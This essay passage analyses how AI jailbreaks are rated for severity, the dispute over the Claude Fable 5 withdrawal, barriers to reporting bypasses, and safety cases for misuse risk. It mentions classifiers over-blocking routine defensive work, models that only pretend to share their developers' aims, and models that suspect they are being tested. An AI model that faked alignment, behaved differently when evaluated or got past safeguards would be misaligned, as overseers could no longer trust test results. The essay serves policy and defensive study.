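- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could obtain the technique

Capability gain depends on how much hacking skill a bypass replaces, while ease of weaponization depends on how much skill with language models it requires. A bypass that gives expert-level help with an attack but works only for someone very good at prompting would score high for gain and low for ease. Unreliable output lowers the score for gain, because an attacker who has to pick the one good answer out of ten still needs the expertise the model was supposed to replace.

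The grader adds the four scores and converts the total into one of five levels: informational (CJS-0), low, medium, high and critical (CJS-4). Each level is meant to be several times more serious than the one below. In *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks*, Mitchell (2026) gives an example of each extreme. A publicly shared prompt that disables a model's safety behaviour across many kinds of attack rates CJS-4, while getting a model to repeat a database attack from common tutorials rates CJS-0.

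Adding the scores can hide a serious problem. A bypass with the top score of 4 for capability gain and zero on the other axes has the same total as one that scores 1 on each, yet the first might have revealed an unknown flaw in software that millions of people use. Anthropic therefore treats the total as a minimum that graders can raise but never lower. They might raise it if a single output is dangerous enough on its own, if a fix is unlikely soon, or if the bypass becomes worse when combined with others.

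The ban on lowering the result stops a developer from arguing down a bad score at the end of grading, but it offers less protection at the start. If capability gain is zero, grading stops and the bypass rates CJS-0, however broad, easy or well known it is. A developer that wants a low rating can get one by arguing that an existing tool does the same thing, so the choice of comparison tools matters more than any other judgement in the scale.

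Anthropic illustrates the effect of that comparison with Log4Shell, a severe flaw in widely used software. If someone had bypassed a model's safeguards and used the model to find Log4Shell in December 2021, when the flaw became public, the capability gain would have been large, assuming no other tool could find it then. If someone does the same today, the gain and the rating are both zero, because every security scanner detects the flaw. Attackers can still exploit Log4Shell on unpatched systems, but they no longer need the model to find it.

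### The Frontier Model Forum's version

In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum released version 1.0 of its Jailbreak Rating Framework, which closely resembles Anthropic's draft and is also for cyber misuse. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* notes that Anthropic is a founding member of the Forum but found no confirmation that the company helped write the Forum's framework.

| | Cyber Jailbreak Severity scale | Jailbreak Rating Framework |
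|---|---|---|
| What an attacker gains | Capability gain, breadth | "Severity": capability gain, capability scope |
| How easily attackers can use it | Ease of weaponization, discoverability | "Likelihood": ease of deployment, ease of discovery |
| Scores for capability gain | 0 to 4 | 0 to 3 |
| Final rating | CJS-0 to CJS-4 | Low to critical |
| Capability gain of zero | Rating stops at CJS-0 | Company handles the bypass through its usual policies |

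The Forum scores each of the four factors from 0 to 3. For scope, a bypass scores 0 if it works for only one action or target, and 3 if it works for at least two unrelated kinds of attack without redesign. For deployment, it scores 0 if an expert has to steer the model throughout, and 3 if a novice can start an automated attack with little effort. For discovery, it scores 0 if finding it takes a lot of money, special access or specialised infrastructure, and 3 if anyone can look it up.

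Capability gain again has the most influence, and Tom's Hardware describes it as a floor and a ceiling for the other scores. A bypass that gets a model to overwhelm a website with traffic scores zero if criminals already sell an equally good service, and higher if the model's version is better than anything for sale.

The Forum's gain score uses a different comparison at each end of its scale. A score of 0 means the attacker gets no improvement over other models and tools, while a 3 means the attacker gets about what the model could do without safeguards. These definitions fit together well for a very capable model but can conflict for a weak one, because a bypass that defeats every safeguard may still give attackers nothing they couldn't get elsewhere. The score would presumably be 0 in that case, since the Forum regards a bypass with no advantage over the alternatives as meaningless for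 its ratings.

A zero given in 2026 may also mean something different from a zero given in 2028, because the other tools used for comparison will have changed. A published rating is therefore hard to interpret without its date and a list of those tools.

Kumari reports that Microsoft, another founding member, judges incidents by their consequences, such as unauthorised access, and not by the bypass technique alone. By that standard, the same technique could be a minor problem in a chatbot but a serious one in an agent that controls a company's files. Neither scale has a separate score for what the bypassed system is connected to.

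The Forum is taking comments on its framework until December 21, 2026, and advises against relying on it before then. Nobody has yet shown that different graders would give the same bypass the same rating on either scale. A simple check would be to have several teams rate the same 30 bypasses and compare their ratings.

### The withdrawal and return of Claude Fable 5

Anthropic drafted its scale after a dispute over one bypass took its newest models offline for nearly three weeks. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 to the public on June 9, 2026. Only selected Glasswing partners received Mythos 5, the less restricted version of the same model. Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* cites a source close to Anthropic who said the company had told the government about the release several times and the government did not object.

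Researchers at Amazon then found a way to get Fable 5 to identify several software vulnerabilities. In one case, the model also wrote code demonstrating how to exploit the flaw. On the evening of June 11, Amazon called administration officials to share its findings, and at least five other companies called that night or the next morning. Officials spent hours on June 12 trying to persuade Anthropic to withdraw the model. A source at Anthropic told Axios that the government gave the company 90 minutes to do so, citing a national security threat without giving details.

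That evening the government imposed export controls, which limit who may receive sensitive technology. The order barred foreign nationals from using either model, whether abroad or in the United States. Anthropic could not reliably check users' nationality in real time, so it shut both models down for everyone.

The government worried that a bypass might expose the abilities of a model it considered unusually dangerous. A source familiar with its thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness". According to the source, the company dismissed the finding as isolated when it should have fixed the problem or paused access, which would have made the order unnecessary.

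Anthropic called the order a misunderstanding. In its statement of June 12, summarised in *Anthropic Suspends Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Access* (2026), the company described the bypass as narrow and the vulnerabilities as minor and already known. It warned that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially stop the release of new models.

Anthropic then tested other models on what Amazon had found. Many weaker models, including Kimi K2.7, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, found the same flaws. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could also produce the same demonstration of an exploit. Anthropic concluded that the technique had exposed none of the abilities that set Mythos apart.

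Anthropic attributes the result to how it sets its classifiers. They are meant to block clearly harmful and ambiguous requests, but they also block some that are probably harmless. This "safety margin" makes it less likely that a harmful request gets through, and Anthropic made it larger for Fable 5 than for any earlier model. In its view, Amazon's technique only got requests within this margin past the classifiers. A narrow harmful bypass would have unlocked a specific dangerous behaviour, and a universal jailbreak would have unlocked a whole class of them.

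Katie Moussouris, who runs the security company Luta Security and built Microsoft's first bounty program, read Amazon's report after Anthropic shared it with her. She told Axios that the government's response seemed far out of line with the report's contents. She said the researchers had asked questions that ordinary defenders would ask, and that defenders need models to answer them.

Anthropic nonetheless trained a new classifier. It blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time but also flags more harmless requests during routine coding. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the US Commerce Department's AI testing body, tested the old and new safeguards. Anthropic reports that its researchers considered both extraordinarily strong.

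On June 26 the government let Anthropic restore Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations, which Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* describes as operators and defenders of critical infrastructure. The government lifted the controls on June 30, and Fable 5 returned to the public on July 1. FAR.AI tested Fable 5 that month and reported no universal jailbreak in *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*.

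### What counts as severe, and who decides

Anthropic judged the bypass by comparing its results with what other tools could do. The government seems to have started from what the model could do without safeguards. An administration official told Axios that other models were not national security threats because they fell short of the bar Mythos had set. If the model is that dangerous without safeguards, any gap in them is worrying even before anyone knows its size.

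Anthropic's comparison is good evidence that Amazon's findings were not dangerous in themselves. But those findings only set a lower limit on what the technique could do. It might reveal flaws that only Fable 5 can find if applied to harder software. To check this, a tester could select vulnerabilities that Mythos 5 finds and weaker models miss, then see how many Fable 5 finds with the bypass. Anthropic instead published how weaker models performed on the vulnerabilities Amazon had already found.

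Grading a bypass only by the most the model can do makes every bypass of a very capable model an emergency, even one that gets it to do routine work. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model fully resistant to bypasses, so a government that followed this rule would keep shutting models down. Each shutdown would also take a useful tool away from defenders.

Amazon's bypass would probably rate CJS-0 on Anthropic's scale, because weaker models produced the same results. The rating would only weakly support Anthropic's position, since the company wrote the scale after the dispute and chose the comparison models. The wider dispute over how much a developer should be able to rely on other companies' models for its baseline also affects the release decision.

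Everyone who judged this bypass had other interests at stake. Anthropic wanted to keep selling its model. Amazon was a major investor in Anthropic and resold its models. The administration had long been in conflict with Anthropic over how people could use its models. The official who spoke to Axios said any model at or above the level of Mythos would have to go through the administration, and another person called this "a de-facto licensing regime". Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick later wrote that his department and Anthropic had worked together to "analyze and approve Fable 5", according to Paubox's *Commerce Department lifts export controls on two Anthropic AI models*.

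A shared scale could have helped the two sides find where they disagreed. They might have agreed that the bypass was narrow and easy to use, and disagreed only about capability gain, which testers can measure. But a scale cannot determine who has the authority to act during testing. Anthropic has since promised the government earlier access to models and their safeguards, and quick notice of significant bypasses.

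### From the first warning to a tested fix

The time that matters for risk runs from when the first attacker has a bypass to when the fix reaches every route to the model. Suppose a bypass circulates privately for 20 days before someone reports it. The developer takes two days to confirm and grade it, three to build a fix, two to test the fix and five to get it to all its cloud resellers. The developer could truthfully say it had a tested fix within a week of the report, but attackers would have had the bypass for 32 days. That is longer than the month Clymer and colleagues allow for a response in their simulation, even before counting any time lost to negotiations.

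Most of the delay in this example comes before the report, so better detection would help more than faster repairs. Anthropic is setting up a team to watch its main reporting channels around the clock. It promises to start deploying preliminary protections as soon as it confirms that a bypass is among the most severe, such as one that attackers are using to cause devastating damage to power grids or banks.

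After building a fix, the developer has to check that it works on more than the reported example. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 as US lifts export controls* points out that the new classifier recognises the request but leaves the model's ability unchanged, so Fable 5 can still find the vulnerabilities in Amazon's report. Anthropic's block rate of more than 99% applies to the technique Amazon described. A block rate for new variations, written by testers who know how the fix works, would be better evidence of how long the fix will last.

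A fix can also make the model less useful. Suppose users send ten million harmless coding requests a day. If a new classifier raises the share wrongly blocked from 1% to 2%, it blocks 100,000 more of them a day. Anthropic said false alarms would rise but did not give a rate. Security professionals had already complained that Fable 5 was blocking routine defensive work. *Fable's Return and Fallout* reports that within days of the model's return, some users thought its performance had worsened. These complaints do not prove that the fix was responsible, but a developer can check by running the same ordinary tasks before and after the change.

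When the new classifier blocks a request, Fable 5 passes it to Opus 4.8, one of the models that had found the same vulnerabilities in Anthropic's tests. The fix may therefore do little to keep information about these vulnerabilities from attackers. It mainly stops them from using the bypass for tasks that only Fable 5 can do, which makes sense if the technique might have gone further than Amazon's examples.

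If a fix will take too long, the developer can restrict access by suspending the accounts using the bypass, turning off one feature or route, limiting the model to vetted customers, or withdrawing it completely. The narrower options cause less disruption, but they depend on controls the developer has already built and tested. When an order applied to foreign nationals, Anthropic could not separate them from other users, so everyone lost access.

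### Why researchers struggle to report bypasses

Fixing bypasses quickly depends on outsiders being able to report them to developers. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that OpenAI and Anthropic are the only leading developers with concrete channels for reporting bypasses. Google DeepMind, SpaceXAI and Meta exclude bypasses from any programs they have for reporting security flaws.

Google argues that these problems need long-term work across several disciplines and do not suit such a program. It directs people to the feedback buttons in its products. Users can flag a bad response there but can't explain the technique behind it, and they get no confirmation that anyone has read the report. Barton-Cooper and Gleave also dispute that the problems need long-term work, because some methods can block a whole class of bypasses after seeing only a few examples.

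Even a developer that provides an address for reports may not respond. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper emailed SpaceXAI about a universal jailbreak and included redacted evidence that the jailbreak had produced clear instructions for a chemical weapon. He received only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave suggest that fear of lawsuits may contribute to developers not responding, because a record that the company knew of a danger could help people who later sue it.

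Nondisclosure agreements are another obstacle. Developers have good reason to keep a working bypass secret until they have fixed it, but Anthropic's program for chemical and biological bypasses forbids participants from discussing even fixed ones without its consent, and OpenAI's agreement covers all findings and communications. A researcher whose bypass also works on a rival's model may not be free to warn the rival. Some researchers publish their findings online instead of signing, which gives attackers the method before any developer has fixed the bypass.

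Developers grade most reports themselves, often by criteria they do not publish. They have a reason to grade them low, because they like to advertise that their models withstood outside testing. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want published criteria, a way to appeal to an independent expert, and agreements that let researchers describe their work in general terms after a fix or a reasonable delay. They also want researchers to be free to notify governments and every affected developer.

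Developers already share some information about threats through the Frontier Model Forum. *The AI Security Landscape*, from the Forum, lists six member companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. SpaceXAI, whose Grok 4.5 had the most universal jailbreaks in FAR.AI's tests, is not on that list.

For the longer term, Barton-Cooper and Gleave propose an independent clearing house that would receive reports, grade them by one standard and alert all affected developers and the relevant government bodies at once. It would give developers a limited time to fix bypasses before researchers could publish, and it would release figures on how often bypasses occur, how severe they are and how long each company takes to fix them. Software security has had a similar body, the CERT Coordination Center, since 1988. In July 2026, researchers from several US universities released FLARE-AI,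 a tool that sends reports about AI models into that center's process.

A clearing house would hold working bypasses for many models in one place, giving thieves a strong reason to target it. It would also need cooperation from companies that may prefer to keep their weaknesses private. But its figures on repair times would fill a large gap. Safety cases like the one from Clymer and colleagues depend on how quickly a developer responds, and outsiders currently have little evidence of this beyond the developer's own account.

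## Assembling the argument and deciding whether the risk is acceptable

A safety case combines the threat model, test results, risk estimate and plan for handling bypasses into one argument, so that a reviewer can see what follows if any piece of evidence is wrong. The developer also has to state how much risk it will accept, because otherwise there is no definite claim for the argument to support.

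### Five claims that all have to hold

Clymer and colleagues arrange their argument as a tree. The top claim is that the assistant does not raise the risk above a set limit, and each lower claim supports the one above it. Five claims summarize the tree.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | Question most likely to break it |
|---|---|---|
| No other pathway matters | Capability tests across the whole class of harm, interpreted by experts | Which pathways did nobody test, and would an agent open one of them? |
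| The tests are conservative | Representative requests, the same safeguards customers face, and testers better than the attackers | What is the easiest route that the red team did not try? |
| The risk estimate is conservative | Reasons to think that each input and assumption errs towards more risk | Which input needs the smallest change to push the estimate over the limit? |
| The developer responds in time | Records of past repairs and timed rehearsals | How long did attackers have the last serious bypass before the fix reached every route? |
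| Safeguards stay in place | A log of every change, with new tests after each one | Who can loosen a safeguard, and who would notice? |

The conclusion depends on all five claims being true. A reviewer who is 95% confident in each claim, and whose doubts about them are independent, should be only about 77% confident that all five are true. Some errors also matter more than others. A missed pathway makes the risk estimate too low all year, while a slow response may make it wrong for only a few weeks.

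Much of the evidence in the paper's tree is less solid than the tree's structure suggests. The tree lists only expert assessment as evidence for four claims: that no other pathway matters, that the test requests are representative, that the uplift model is cautious, and that the simulation of a sudden safeguard failure is cautious. Expert judgement may be the best evidence available for these claims, but a reviewer can weigh it only if the experts explain their reasoning and the developer reports any dissent.

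The claim about response time rests on the developer's own policies, which describe what it intends to do. Clymer and colleagues suggest that developers rehearse their response before release. A timed rehearsal would be much stronger evidence than a written policy.

The paper cites the developer's commitments as evidence that safeguards will stay in place, and adds that nobody outside the company seems both motivated and able to remove them. The company itself is more likely to weaken them. Customers complain when a model blocks legitimate work, so a developer always has a reason to make its classifiers less strict.

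The tests also have to show how the model will behave after release. Clymer and colleagues consider three reasons why it might behave very differently from how it did in testing: rare harmful behaviour that tests happen to miss, training data that someone has tampered with, and a model that only pretends to share its developer's aims. They dismiss the first partly because the assistant cannot cause large-scale harm by itself, and the third partly because models did not seem able to keep up the pretence through safety testing. Both arguments were reasonable for the assistants of early 2025 but are weaker for agents that have since broken into real organisations and that often suspect they are being tested. A developer copying this part of the tree would therefore need new evidence.

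### Three ways to set the limit

One way to set the limit is to fix an amount of expected harm, such as the $5 million a year in the utility example. Anyone can then compare the estimate with the limit and see if the developer later raises the limit. But the number is hard to justify. A separate limit for each developer also doesn't cap the total, since five developers that each add $5 million a year add $25 million together.

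In the paper by Clymer and colleagues, a hypothetical developer sets its risk limit by comparison with a less capable model. If a company considered an older model safe enough to release without safeguards, a newer one should be no more dangerous with its safeguards on. Suppose the older model, without safeguards, added $3 million a year to the risk of the utility attack. If the new assistant's safeguards triple the time an attack takes, it adds $2.0 million a year, which is below that limit.

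This comparison is useful because an error in the estimated number of attackers affects both models alike. If there are three times as many attackers as the developer thought, the older model adds $9 million and the new one $6 million, so the new one still passes. But the method assumes that the older model's risk was acceptable, and perhaps nobody ever checked that. Here, the new model passes even though $6 million is over the fixed limit of $5 million.

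A developer can also argue that its model adds little risk to the baseline. This depends on whether the baseline includes other companies' models, which has long been disputed.

All three methods count only harm, although a strong cyber model also helps defenders. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla rated as high severity. Clymer and colleagues leave such benefits out of their safety case but note that the uplift model can represent better defences as a lower chance of success or less damage per attack. If better defences at utilities cut every attacker's chance of success by a third, expected damage with a threefold slowdown would fall from $6.6 million to $4.4 million, below the $4.6 million expected without any AI.

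However, a developer can count only the repairs that vetted access would not have produced as a benefit of public release. OpenAI at first offered GPT-6 Cyber only to a small group of vetted customers, and Mozilla could still begin releasing fixes.

### When every developer measures against the others

Suppose two developers offer equally capable models without safeguards, and either model alone would raise the expected damage to the utility from $4.6 million to $27.0 million a year. Each developer can truthfully say that its own model adds nothing, because attackers could use the other. Together the two models add $22.4 million a year, but under the baseline test, neither developer is responsible for any of it.

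The total risk can also rise gradually even if every developer follows the rule. Suppose the rule allows each release to add up to 10% to the risk that exists at the time, and each new model gives attackers something that earlier ones did not. After five releases that use the full allowance, expected damage rises from $4.6 million to $7.4 million. After twenty, it is about $31 million, more than for a single unsafeguarded model in the original example. Twenty releases could happen quickly. TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026) lists eight from four companies between November 9 and 18 alone, though many releases would add much less than 10%.

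Developers can reasonably reply that if a rival has already released an equally capable model without safeguards, strict safeguards on a second model may protect nobody, because attackers will use the first. Those safeguards would still block students, researchers and defenders. A developer should judge a release by what it changes, and here loosening the safeguards would change little for attackers and help legitimate users.

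I find this convincing only while the rival's model stays available and unprotected.

If a developer relaxes its safeguards because a rival's model is unprotected, the rival may later repair its own safeguards or withdraw the model, leaving the developer's model as the easiest route for attackers. The rival also has less reason to make repairs once it can point to a second unprotected model. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, found that several companies measure risk relative to competitors and warned that this practice could collectively weaken standards.

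OpenAI's framework has such a provision, which *OpenAI Updates Safety Framework, Signals Flexibility Amid AI Race* describes as a response to growing competitive pressure. OpenAI may relax its requirements after a rival's release only if the overall risk does not meaningfully increase and its own safeguards remain more protective.

The second condition, presumably a comparison with the rival's safeguards, limits the race to weaken safeguards. Two companies that both follow it cannot drive each other's standards down, because neither may lower its safeguards to the other's level. But if a third company ignores the rule, both can still lower their safeguards to just above that company's standard. The first condition has the same problem as the 10% rule, because a company can make a series of changes that are each too small to count as meaningful.

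A developer can make the dispute easier to judge by publishing two estimates. One would estimate how much risk its model adds to a world with no comparable models, and the other how much it adds to the world as it is. If only the second is low, readers know that the argument depends on other companies' behaviour. The developer should then name the models its argument relies on and commit to reassessing the risk if they change.

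### What laws and company policies require

The EU's AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models that pose systemic, or very large-scale, risks. Stelling and colleagues explain that developers can show compliance by signing the Act's Code of Practice, which requires them to give the EU's AI Office a framework that meets set criteria. Signatories must define in advance what risk they will accept and go ahead only if a model meets that standard. They must also include a safety margin to allow for errors in the assessment and for safeguards that fail.

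In the utility example, a developer who thought there was a 20% chance of only a 1.5-fold slowdown had an expected added risk of $4.2 million, which is under the $5 million limit. But a 20% margin would lower the working limit to $4 million, and the assistant would fail. Anthropic's classifiers have a different kind of "safety margin". Widening it makes bypasses harder, but does not show that the risk estimate leaves room for error.

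California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish their frameworks and allows fines of up to $1 million for each violation of a company's own framework. Stelling and colleagues note that it is legally unclear what counts as a violation. A law like this also gives companies a reason to make few or vague commitments, which are harder to violate.

In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian law and the EU Code. Its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation and includes internal practices that go beyond the law. A reader looking for an enforceable promise therefore has to check which of the two documents contains it.

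In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI promised Safeguards Reports, which set out the evidence for a model's safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group assesses the remaining risk. In the framework, OpenAI says it will confirm internally and show externally that its safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI plans to rewrite the framework, which may change these terms.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy relies on capability thresholds and periodic risk reports. It has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known weapon. It reaches CB-2 if it can functionally replace the rare experts needed to develop a new weapon. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) lists changes to the policy since the previous report, including a revised threshold for new weapons.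 This list lets outsiders check whether a model fell below a threshold because of its abilities or because the threshold changed.

The report's argument that the risk from misaligned models is low consists of eight numbered claims, including that the threat modelling is sufficient. This is similar in form to a safety case, though it addresses misalignment rather than misuse. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026) point out in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* that Google DeepMind's framework also provides for safety cases.

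### Reading the evidence for Claude Fable 5.2

Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.2 to the public on November 9, 2026. OpenAI and Google released newer models the following week, but Fable 5.2 is a useful example because its safeguards rest partly on evidence from earlier versions. As with those versions, Fable is the public form of the model, while organisations must apply for access to Mythos, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

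Anthropic judged that another pathway, the creation of new biological weapons, was not yet a major concern because Mythos 5.2 had not reached the CB-2 threshold. *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes the supporting evidence from the system card, Anthropic's report on its tests. Teams used the model on demanding scientific tasks, including one on viruses that infect bacteria. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' work without the model would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with Claude Opus 5.5. But no team's report has yet scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often misjudged which ideas were new.

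These results suggest that the model saves experts a lot of time but does not yet make up for missing expertise. Whether that falls short of CB-2 is a judgement. thezvi agrees with Anthropic's decision but asks what result would have changed it. If Anthropic had stated beforehand that, say, a feasibility score of 6 would count as crossing the threshold, readers could have checked the decision against the data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the previous version, Fable 5.1, already said the company held its CB-2 judgement "with some uncertainty".

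**Were the safeguard tests conservative?** Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports Anthropic's claim that Fable 5.2's safeguards are as robust as Fable 5.1's. In early testing, they also blocked about 55% fewer requests overall, about 60% fewer in cybersecurity and about 40% fewer in biology.

New safeguards can block fewer harmless requests and still stop harmful ones, but a fall in total blocks doesn't show that they do. Suppose the old safeguards blocked 1,000 requests, of which 950 were harmless and 50 harmful, and the new ones block 450. The new safeguards might have blocked 400 harmless requests and all 50 harmful ones, which would be a clear improvement, or 440 harmless requests and only 10 harmful ones. To tell which happened, a reader needs the block rate for harmful requests, including disguised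 ones.

The comparison also requires looking at earlier releases, because Fable 5.1 used the same biological safeguards as Fable 5. Help Net Security's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is out for public use* (2026) reports that more than 1,000 hours of testing found no universal jailbreak for those safeguards. That is a serious effort, but the 20 attackers a year in the utility example would put in 1,600 hours between them even if each worked only two 40-hour weeks. They would be less skilled than the testers, but they could draw on five months of other people's discoveries, because Fable 5 came out in June.

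For cyber misuse, the Fable 5.1 system card states that Anthropic had found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. This doesn't rule out a jailbreak rated high, one level lower. Fable 5.1's safeguards had also changed to let users look for vulnerabilities in source code.

Outsiders can check part of the robustness claim by running the same attacks on Fable 5.1 and 5.2 while both versions are available and comparing the results. To run the paired test described earlier, they would need a version without safeguards.

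Any test of the model's own refusals is also open to doubt, because the model may suspect it is being tested. Help Net Security reports that Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 expressed suspicion of being evaluated more often than any other recent Claude model, and Anthropic acknowledges that this makes their behaviour in real use harder to predict.

**Is the risk estimate conservative?** CB-1 and CB-2 describe what a model can do, so judging a model against them does not produce an estimate of expected harm. To make that estimate, a reader would have to assume how many attackers there are, how persistent they are and how much damage each success causes. Another reader could reasonably make assumptions that give ten times the risk.

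**Would Anthropic respond in time?** The safeguards monitor activity across several requests, and most customers' data stays available for safety monitoring for 30 days. In the earlier example, attackers had a bypass for 32 days before the fix reached every route. Unless Anthropic keeps records of suspicious activity for longer, it could not trace the first two days of that misuse by then. Eligible business customers can keep using the models with no data retention until they adopt a new system that runs the monitoring on their own infrastructure. Outsiders cannot tell how much misuse the monitoring catches or how fast the company acts on it.

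**Will the safeguards stay in place?** Fable 5.2 is available through Amazon, Google and Microsoft as well as Anthropic, and an outsider can send the same test requests through each and compare the responses. Changes inside the company are harder to follow, because only Anthropic knows who approved each one and what tests followed. The large fall in blocked requests between two versions shows how much the safeguards can change in about two months.

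Access to the less restricted version is also growing. Anthropic has expanded its verification programs, and its Enterprise customers can use Mythos 5.2 through a security product without joining the cyber program. Evidence about Fable's safeguards does not cover these users.

### What critics found

Stelling and colleagues at SaferAI scored the frameworks of 12 companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Anthropic scored highest (34%) and Cohere lowest (8%), and the median was 18%. The table compares the median in each area with the score of an imaginary company that adopted the best practice found anywhere in the group.

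| Area | Median | All the best practices combined |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |

An imaginary company that combined the best existing practices would score 54% overall, three times the median. The gap is widest in governance, perhaps because companies can copy arrangements from other industries. The imaginary company would still score only 39% for analysing risk, which suggests that the methods themselves are immature.

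Some of the companies' lowest scores were on things a safety case depends on. Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without saying how to measure them. Most scored near zero on looking for unknown risks, so their frameworks offer little support for the claim that no other pathway matters. Seven of the 12 scored zero on internal audit. Companies also often wrote that they "may consider" major steps such as a pause, which makes it hard to show later that they broke a promise.

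The scores measure whether a document contains a commitment, but a company may do more or less than it writes down. The criteria follow an earlier proposal by one of the study's authors, and another group might weight them differently. Some of the frameworks have changed since 2025. According to the study, low scores may be natural in such a young field, and flexible wording may be practical while so much is uncertain.

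Feakins and colleagues criticise AI safety cases from the standpoint of the industries that developed the method. Britain's nuclear industry formally adopted it in 1965. In such industries, engineers start the safety case alongside the design and update it until the system is retired. AI safety cases mostly begin when a finished model is about to be released. Feakins and colleagues contrast this with aircraft engines, which are safe because of decisions made throughout their design, with testing as only one step among many. An AI developer that says its tests found no problem has given only the last part of a safety case.

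They also object to claims that rest directly on evidence, with no argument for why the evidence is enough. Their example is a 2024 template that supports the claim that a system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack with test results alone. The danger is "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms a decision the company has already made.

These criticisms apply only partly to the misuse case from Clymer and colleagues. It requires continuous red-teaming after release and treats the argument as an ongoing process. But it starts from a model that already has dangerous abilities, and does not address whether the developer could have avoided them, for example by filtering the training data. The second objection also applies where the case relies on expert assessment without further support.

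OpenAI has since moved towards the older practice. It now requires a safety review before a model advances from research to internal use and then to public release, and evaluates both the model and the safeguards at each stage. These reviews could also collect evidence about misuse from the beginning.

### The case for independent reviewers

A developer that writes its own safety case chooses the threat model, the testers, the risk limit and the experts whose judgement supports the weakest claims. It also earns money if the argument succeeds. Even honest staff may stop looking for objections once they have enough evidence to release the model.

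Internal review is only a limited check. OpenAI says its advisory group may review these decisions and a committee of its foundation's board may oversee them, but both belong to the organisation that wants to release the model. Anthropic's August risk report includes a review by Claude of its misalignment assessment. An AI reviewer may spot gaps in the reasoning, but a review by the company's own model is not independent.

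An independent reviewer would be most useful where the tree depends on judgement or private records. The reviewer could ask other experts to list pathways, rerun the risk estimate with less favourable inputs, inspect the log of safeguard changes and time the developer's response to a planted bypass. The reviewer needs the right to publish a disagreement, because otherwise a developer could keep commissioning reviews until it got a favourable one.

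Developers' first objection is that a full safety case would show attackers which routes were hardest to defend and which pathways most worried the experts. This is a good reason to withhold details from the public, but developers could still show them to a reviewer bound by confidentiality. The EU Code already has companies send their frameworks to the AI Office. A developer could publish the claims, the limit, the reviewer's verdict and a description of what it left out, while keeping the attacks private.

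The objection that safety reviews slow companies down is harder to answer. OpenAI acknowledges that its new requirements delay model releases. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic has delayed training its next model by at least six weeks to strengthen its safeguards. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, calls this a substantial delay when leading American companies are often only a few months apart. If a company submits to a slow review and its rivals do not, it may lose customers to less careful developers, which could raise the overall risk.

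That objection is strongest against voluntary review. A requirement that applied to every company would remove most of the disadvantage, at least within one country. Amodei has proposed such a law, which would require testing by government agencies or licensed outsiders and let regulators block a release. Clymer and colleagues describe versions of their method that take less work. A reviewer could also concentrate on what has changed since the last release. thezvi likes this approach in Anthropic's misalignment assessments but warns that a company may keep repeating an old argument after many small changes have undermined it. A full review at fixed intervals would guard against that.

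Reviewers can establish whether an estimate of $2 million is sound, but their expertise does not qualify them to decide whether $5 million is the right limit. The people who would bear the damage have a claim to help set that limit, but at present the developer usually decides for them.
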